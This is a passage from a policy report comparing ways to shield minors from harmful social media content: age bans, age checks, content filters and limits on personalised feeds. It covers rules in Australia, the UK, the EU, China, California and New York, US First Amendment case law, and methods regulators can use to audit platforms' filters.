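Most of the under-16s who had accounts before the ban still had them in March or had created new ones. The regulator, eSafety, blamed the platforms for not applying effective age assurance, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). In March, it said it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, which face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The government has since announced plans to double the maximum fine.

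The survey covers only the early months, and Meta says it now uses AI to find underage accounts and has made it harder for children to sign up again. It is too early to conclude that age checks can't work, because platforms in Australia have relied heavily on inferring users' ages. Griffiths wrote that the evidence did not yet show that the models used there could enforce a ban on under-16s effectively while preserving privacy.

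### Privacy

A platform can't identify children without also checking adults. Jackson reports that many adults are uncomfortable giving biometric or financial data to age-check companies they have never heard of, and points to a breach at the chat service Discord that involved British users' government ID. There is also concern that small services with no practical way to check ages will close.

The British government replies that many adults won't need a new check. Its *Fact sheet new rules to protect children online* gives as examples an account open for more than 16 years, one with a credit card attached, and one linked to an email address that another service has already age-verified. Using account data this way is more reliable than inferring age from behaviour, because an account more than 16 years old is very unlikely to belong to someone under 16. It helps young adults less, since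 their accounts are newer, and their faces are the hardest to tell from a teenager's.

Another reply is that the checks can be designed to share less data. Facial estimation doesn't require a name, and a digital identity service can tell a platform that someone is over 16 without passing on their identity document. Fewer companies then hold sensitive data, but at least one still has to handle it, so the Discord breach remains a fair objection.

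Companies that use inference argue that it avoids these intrusions. But it requires them to analyse the behaviour of all their users, including children, who may not know it is happening. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, accepts inference for finding under-13s who have got past a robust age check, if the company can show it is necessary, proportionate and effective. Ofcom reports that the ICO does not consider it an appropriate substitute for a robust check.

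A platform could avoid most age checks by giving everyone the teenagers' feed and asking for proof of age only from those who want the adult one. The five services that check users only when they try to open adult material already work roughly this way, and few of their users complete a check in any month. The platform would only need to avoid mistaking children for adults, not identify every child. Adults who preferred not to prove their age would get the filtered feed too, and the strict filter described earlier would hide a fifth of all harmless videos from them.

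## Which restrictions need accurate filters, and which do not?

A law that turns off personalised feeds for under-18s works equally well whether or not software can recognise a dieting video, because the platform only needs to know who is under 18. To keep dieting videos away from under-18s, the platform also needs to know which videos are about dieting.

The table compares five kinds of rule by what a platform needs to carry them out.

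| Rule | Content labels? | Age checks? | How it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude a category | Yes, nearly complete | Yes, unless adults can't see it either | Missed videos reach children, and false positives hide harmless ones | UK Online Safety Act |
| Limit repetition | Yes, but rough ones are enough | Yes, unless it covers everyone | Viewers still see a few, and nobody counts a new trend | EU guidelines |
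| Serve only approved videos | Yes, before release | Yes, unless families switch it on | The choice of videos shrinks, and teenagers avoid it | China's minors' mode |
| Switch off personalisation | No | Yes | Harmful videos still arrive through followed accounts and search | California's SB 976, New York's SAFE for Kids Act |
| Bar minors | No | Yes | Children lie about their age or watch without an account | Australia, and Britain from May 2027 |

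Switching off personalisation and barring minors don't require content classifiers, but both rely entirely on age checks, which make many mistakes with teenagers close to the age limit.

### Rules about content

Britain's Online Safety Act divides content that is harmful to children into two tiers. According to Ofcom, pornography and material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders must not be available to under-18s at all. Platforms must not push other harmful material, such as violence, abuse and dangerous challenges, into children's feeds. The stricter duty therefore covers material on self-harm and eating disorders, which is hard for software to judge, while the looser one covers graphic violence, which is easier to recognise.

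The Act doesn't require a perfect filter for either tier, so a platform doesn't break the law every time a harmful video gets through. Section 12 requires "proportionate systems and processes designed to" prevent children from encountering the most harmful content, and what is proportionate depends partly on the risks and on the company's size and capacity. As better classifiers become affordable, a large company will find it harder to argue that a weak one is proportionate.

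Ofcom is also adding to its codes of practice, which set out how companies can meet their duties. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published in November, recommends that certain services remove illegal content from children's recommended feeds. The measure still has to pass through Parliament. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using detection software for a wider range of harms.

In the European Union, Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms open to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect their privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on this duty are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply. The guidelines advise platforms to prevent recommendations that could put minors at risk, especially when repeated, and give dieting content as an example. This comes close to a repetition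 limit, though the guidelines don't set a number.

Better Internet for Kids' *Recommender systems and search features*, a plain-language EU guide, says platforms should show children only age-appropriate content, let them reset their feeds completely, and avoid relying too much on passive signals such as viewing time. Relying less on viewing time can help even when a platform has no labels. In the earlier example using X's weights, a diet clip outscored a dance clip by 0.104 to 0.087. Without the points for viewing time, the dance clip would win by 0.047 to −0.016.

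China's Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace, in force since January 2024, require video, social and gaming services to offer a minors' mode that adapts the hours, length of use, functions and content to the child's age. But teenagers can often stay in the ordinary feed, as most of those surveyed in the study of Douyin and Kwai did.

### Rules about features

California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" unless a parent consents. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes this as a feed of users' posts that the service has "recommended, selected, or prioritized" using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. The law makes exceptions for creators the viewer has expressly asked to see and for signals about whether the viewer is a minor. Platforms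 must also let parents limit time on such a feed, with a default limit of one hour a day.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act is similar. Its final rules cover services that show user-generated content and whose users spend at least 20% of their time on personalised feeds, according to Net Influencer's *New York Sets January 2027 Deadline for Kids Act*. By default, minors will see only posts from accounts they follow or select, in a set order such as newest first. Platforms can be liable for up to $5,000 per violation. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026) notes that parents can consent to a personalised feed.

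California passed another law, AB 1709, in 2026. The table compares the three.

| | SB 976 | SAFE for Kids Act | AB 1709 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | Under-18s | Under-18s | Under-16s |
| Restricts | Personalised feeds | Personalised feeds and night-time notifications | Recommendations, endless scrolling and autoplay |
| Status | State can enforce feed rules; age-assessment duty due by 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 25 January 2027 | Takes effect January 2027 |
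| In court | Companies are appealing | Industry group sued in November 2026 | Google, Meta and TikTok sued in November 2026 |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee says an earlier version of AB 1709 would have barred under-16s from having accounts. The final law lets them have accounts without the restricted features and requires platforms to delete any under-16 account that has those features, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). EFF argued in July that the amended bill was still a ban. How close the law comes to a ban depends on the service. Without recommendations, a teenager could still use Instagram to follow friends, but much less of TikTok would be left. TikTok argues that it would have to redesign its service for younger users.

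Meta is suing even though it has agreed to make similar changes as part of $18 billion in settlements with US states, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026).

A feed without personalisation can't respond to a teenager lingering on dieting videos by sending her more of them. But suppose she follows 100 accounts that post equally often, and five are about extreme dieting. If her feed shows the newest posts first, 5% of the posts in it will be about extreme dieting until she changes whom she follows or the platform filters them. An earlier personalised feed may have led her to follow those accounts, as happened to people in the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues.

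A rule against personalisation could also interfere with a repetition limit. To cap dieting videos for one teenager, a platform has to count how many that teenager has seen, and SB 976 restricts using such information to choose which videos come next. It is unclear whether the law would treat such a cap as personalisation. The platform could avoid the problem by spacing out similar videos the same way for everyone.

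Switching off personalisation could make an allow-list small enough for people to review every video on it. California's SB 976 requires a default feed that ignores everything about the viewer except age or status as a minor, which seems to permit one shared feed for every 15-year-old in the state. If that feed contained 2,000 new videos a day and each took a minute to review, six people working six hours a day could check all of them. New York's default feed couldn't be shared this way because it contains only posts from accounts each teenager has chosen.

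### Rules about age

Australia requires age-restricted platforms to take what the eSafety Commissioner calls "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The rule concerns accounts, so a child can still watch whatever a platform shows people who aren't logged in.

Britain plans to close that gap. Its under-16 limit takes effect on 26 May 2027, under regulations that the government laid before Parliament on 8 December 2026. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026) lists 11 services that the government expects the limit to cover, including the latest additions, Discord and Pinterest. The government also plans regulations by May to stop companies from offering features such as infinite feeds to people without an account.

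The British limit applies to services on which people can view other users' content, if the service also meets one of two conditions:

- it has an infinite feed
- it has a prominent way to interact with other users, together with persuasive features such as visible likes, disappearing posts or recommender algorithms

These conditions concern design, so Ofcom won't have to judge any video to decide which services are covered. A company might also be able to take its service out of scope by removing the features.

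Britain will still need accurate filters after the limit takes effect. Sixteen- and 17-year-olds will still have personalised feeds, with autoplay off and overnight curfews on by default, and the Online Safety Act's content duties protect everyone under 18.

### How a filter's accuracy becomes a legal question

Under the First Amendment, US courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its subject or message. The government then has to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well. When a law's purpose has nothing to do with the message, courts apply intermediate scrutiny. This gives the government more room, but the law still can't restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

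A ban can fail strict scrutiny if a working filter would serve the same purpose while restricting less speech. Suppose a state bars teenagers from a platform because of its self-harm videos. The platform can reply that filtering out those videos would protect teenagers and leave everything else available. The state has a good answer if the filter doesn't work, so a company that tells regulators that filters will always miss harmful videos risks weakening its own case against a ban.

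In *United States v. Playboy* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that led most cable companies to show sexual channels only at night. Households could already ask their cable company to block a channel. Fewer than one in 200 had done so, but the Court held that the government had not proved blocking on request ineffective. A cable channel is much easier to block accurately than a category of short videos, because there is no doubt about which channel to block.

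In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Court considered a federal law that threatened commercial websites with penalties if they let children see certain sexual material. It voted five to four to keep the law on hold because the government had not shown that the law would work better than filtering software installed by parents. The majority accepted that filters made mistakes, but filters could also block foreign websites, which the law would be hard to enforce against. After a trial in late 2006, a federal judge found that filters generally blocked about 95% of sexually explicit material, and ruled against the law in March 2007.

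Even imperfect filters could defeat the law, as long as they worked better than it would. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that filters were already available and hadn't solved the problem, so the Court should have asked what the law would add to them. The same objection applies to platforms today, because they already filter teenagers' feeds and most British children still recall seeing harmful content.

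These cases concerned tools that households could choose to use. A state that ordered TikTok to filter out dieting videos would itself be restricting speech based on its subject. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that a state can't create new categories of speech to keep from children. Many videos about extreme dieting would probably have the same protection.

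The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has ruled differently on the content and age requirements in a California law on children's privacy and safety. In 2024, it blocked a requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful content, and suggested that the state could encourage voluntary filters instead. In March 2026, it ruled that the industry group NetChoice hadn't shown that the law's age-estimation requirement was invalid on its face, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026).

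Pornography is different, because states may keep some sexual material from minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, so Texas didn't have to prove that filters would work less well than age checks.

### The ruling on SB 976

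Rules about features can raise the same problem as rules about subjects. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld most of California's SB 976 but blocked a requirement to hide like and share counts from minors by default. Particle.news' *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds California Law Curbing ‘Addictive’ Social Media Feeds* reports that the court found this requirement content-based and not the least restrictive option. JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025) reports that a rule making minors' accounts private by default survived intermediate scrutiny.

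The court left open whether a personalised feed is speech. It said this depends on where the feed falls between expressing a platform's own message and reflecting users' preferences. Meta, TikTok and Google then brought their own cases, with evidence about how their feeds work.

In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the feed rules. He rejected the companies' argument that moderation and personalisation are so intertwined that a law can't restrict one without the other. He reasoned that a platform removing hate speech applies a written judgement that hate speech is bad, but it can show someone cat videos without its executives having any opinion about cats. The software is predicting what the viewer will watch, and Davila called the result "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

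Davila did not have to decide whether filters would be a less restrictive alternative, because he found that the companies had not shown their personalised feeds to be expressive. He also stressed that SB 976 doesn't stop companies from excluding content. He noted that companies may condemn videos that encourage self-harm in their standards while their recommender systems promote the same videos.

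The ruling separates moderation from personalisation more neatly than platforms' systems do. Davila described moderation as an initial gate, but platforms also demote borderline videos during ranking, and X can drop posts afterwards. His distinction can still work if it is based on the information a platform uses. Demoting a video for every viewer would then count as moderation, while changing its score according to a viewer's history would count as personalisation. A repetition limit is hard to classify because it uses information about both the video and the viewer's history.

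*A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (Calvert, 2026) criticizes the ruling for harming platforms' free speech and making it harder for minors to find lawful content they enjoy. Davila answers that minors can still search for it. Searching works for a teenager who knows what to look for, but it helps less for one who has never heard of a recovery community and might have found it through a recommendation.

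The ruling is preliminary, and Davila acknowledged that further evidence could change the outcome. Later in August he refused to pause the feed rules during the companies' appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

The newer cases raise similar arguments. Meta says AB 1709 would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech" (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). Google says the law would hinder YouTube's efforts to give under-16s a safe experience. Google's argument is a version of the less-restrictive-alternative argument, and it would be stronger if YouTube published how well its repetition limit works. The companies also rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

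NetChoice argues that New York's SAFE for Kids Act violates the First Amendment (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). It also says the state doesn't need to replace parents (*New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*). The state replies that its rules give parents a say (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026).

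When someone claims that a measure violates a right such as freedom of expression, British courts consider whether the government could have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising its aim, under the test from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013). A filter that left many children exposed to harmful content might compromise that aim too much to count as an alternative, which would help the government defend its under-16 limit.

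The British government also received evidence about filters while it was deciding on the under-16 limit. In May 2026, Ofcom (2026) reported little change in children's exposure to harmful content and passed its concerns to ministers, who were consulting on restrictions for services, including those built around personalised feeds. The government announced the limit the next month. Ofcom's evidence added to the case for a broader rule, though the timing doesn't prove that it was decisive.

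### When does a ban protect more children than a filter?

Suppose a platform uses the same age checks for either rule and identifies a share *C* of its child users. A filter with recall *R* protects them from that share of harmful videos. A ban removes them from the platform, but a share *r* come back, perhaps by lying about their age, and see as much harmful content as they did before. Then:

Exposures removed by the filter = *C* × *R*

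Exposures removed by the ban = *C* × (1 − *r*)

*C* appears in both, so the ban removes more only if *r* is smaller than 1 − *R*, meaning that the share of barred children who come back is smaller than the share of harmful videos that the filter misses. The ban loses its advantage once 15% of the barred children return if the filter's recall is 85%, or once half of them return if recall is 50%.

The comparison probably makes the ban look slightly better than it is, because a child has more reason to lie to a platform that bars under-16s than to one that filters their feed. In Australia, the share of children using the restricted platforms fell by about a twentieth in the first few months. If those who stopped had been seeing a typical amount of harmful video, the ban cut exposure by about 5%. A filter that reached a tenth of children and caught half of the harmful videos would have achieved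 the same reduction. Britain's limit could do better, since it requires highly effective age checks from the start.

Both formulas count only harmful videos. A ban also reduces late-night scrolling and contact with strangers, but it takes away recovery advice, news and harmless entertainment.

The best case for targeted restrictions is that they leave those useful videos in place and protect teenagers of every age. A child barred at 15 can use the ordinary service at 16 and will need a filter then. Targeted rules also give platforms a reason to keep improving their teenage feeds, whereas a platform that officially has no users under 16 has little reason to build anything for the under-16s who still use it. Even strict filtering need not leave a teenager's feed empty.

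Broader restrictions don't require anyone to define the harm in advance. They apply immediately to a trend that no classifier has learned to detect, and to ordinary fitness videos that become harmful only when someone watches many of them. They also depend less on a company that may earn more when it filters less. They have public support too, with nine in ten parents who answered the British government's consultation backing a ban for under-16s, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026). But people chose whether to respond, so support among parents in general may be lower.

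These arguments apply to different harms. If a teenager is unhappy because her feed keeps showing her body-image videos, switching off personalisation stops the feed from concentrating them, without a classifier. This does much less about a graphic suicide video that is spreading among all kinds of users, because accounts they follow can share it and a shared feed of popular videos might include it. The platform needs a fast and accurate filter to catch that video. The eSafety Commissioner warns that single solutions are often simplistic and recommends combining several.

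### How regulators can test a platform's claims

Ofcom has several ways to find out how well a filter works. It can send legally binding requests for information, as it has done with Meta, TikTok and YouTube. It can also require an independent audit by a specialist, or issue remote inspection notices, which let it watch a company's detection systems, moderation, algorithms and age checks in operation. In May, Ofcom was still exploring whether to use audits and inspections.

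Australia's eSafety Commissioner can require platforms to report on the steps they take to keep users safe, and publish what it learns. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for annual independent audits. The European Commission can order them to explain how they design and test their recommender systems, and approved researchers can request internal data.

With this kind of access, a regulator could measure what teenagers actually see. It would take a random sample of the videos shown to accounts registered to minors and have people label them. The sample has to be large because harmful videos are rare. If *p* is the share of harmful videos, the number needed to estimate it to within a fifth, with 95% confidence, is approximately:

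*n* = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − *p*) / *p*

If the true share is 0.15%, as with the moderate filter in the earlier example, this comes to about 64,000 videos. If two reviewers each spend a minute on every video, 36 people could label them all in ten working days. A large platform could easily afford to do this several times a year.

This sample would include the videos that the filter missed, which removal statistics leave out. The regulator should also ask for a separate sample from the feeds of the teenagers who see the most dieting or self-harm content, because an average can hide their exposure. It should settle the definition of harmful content before the first measurement, so that a company cannot improve its figures by narrowing the category.

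An inspection could also test the classifier directly. Ofcom could bring its own labelled videos, including recovery videos that resemble harmful ones, and watch the company run its software on them. This would reveal both the false positive rate and the recall. Ofcom would have to keep the videos secret so that the company couldn't train its classifier on them, and update them often because old examples would reveal little about how the classifier handles new trends.

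A poor result would give Ofcom grounds to ask why a company hadn't used a better system, particularly if a competitor of similar size had one. It wouldn't automatically mean the company had broken British law, because the duty is to run proportionate systems.

Rules about features are much easier to check. To find out whether a default feed in New York is personalised, an inspector could register two accounts as 15-year-olds, follow the same people from both, and watch dieting videos on one and dance videos on the other. If the feeds then start to differ, the platform is probably using the accounts' viewing histories.
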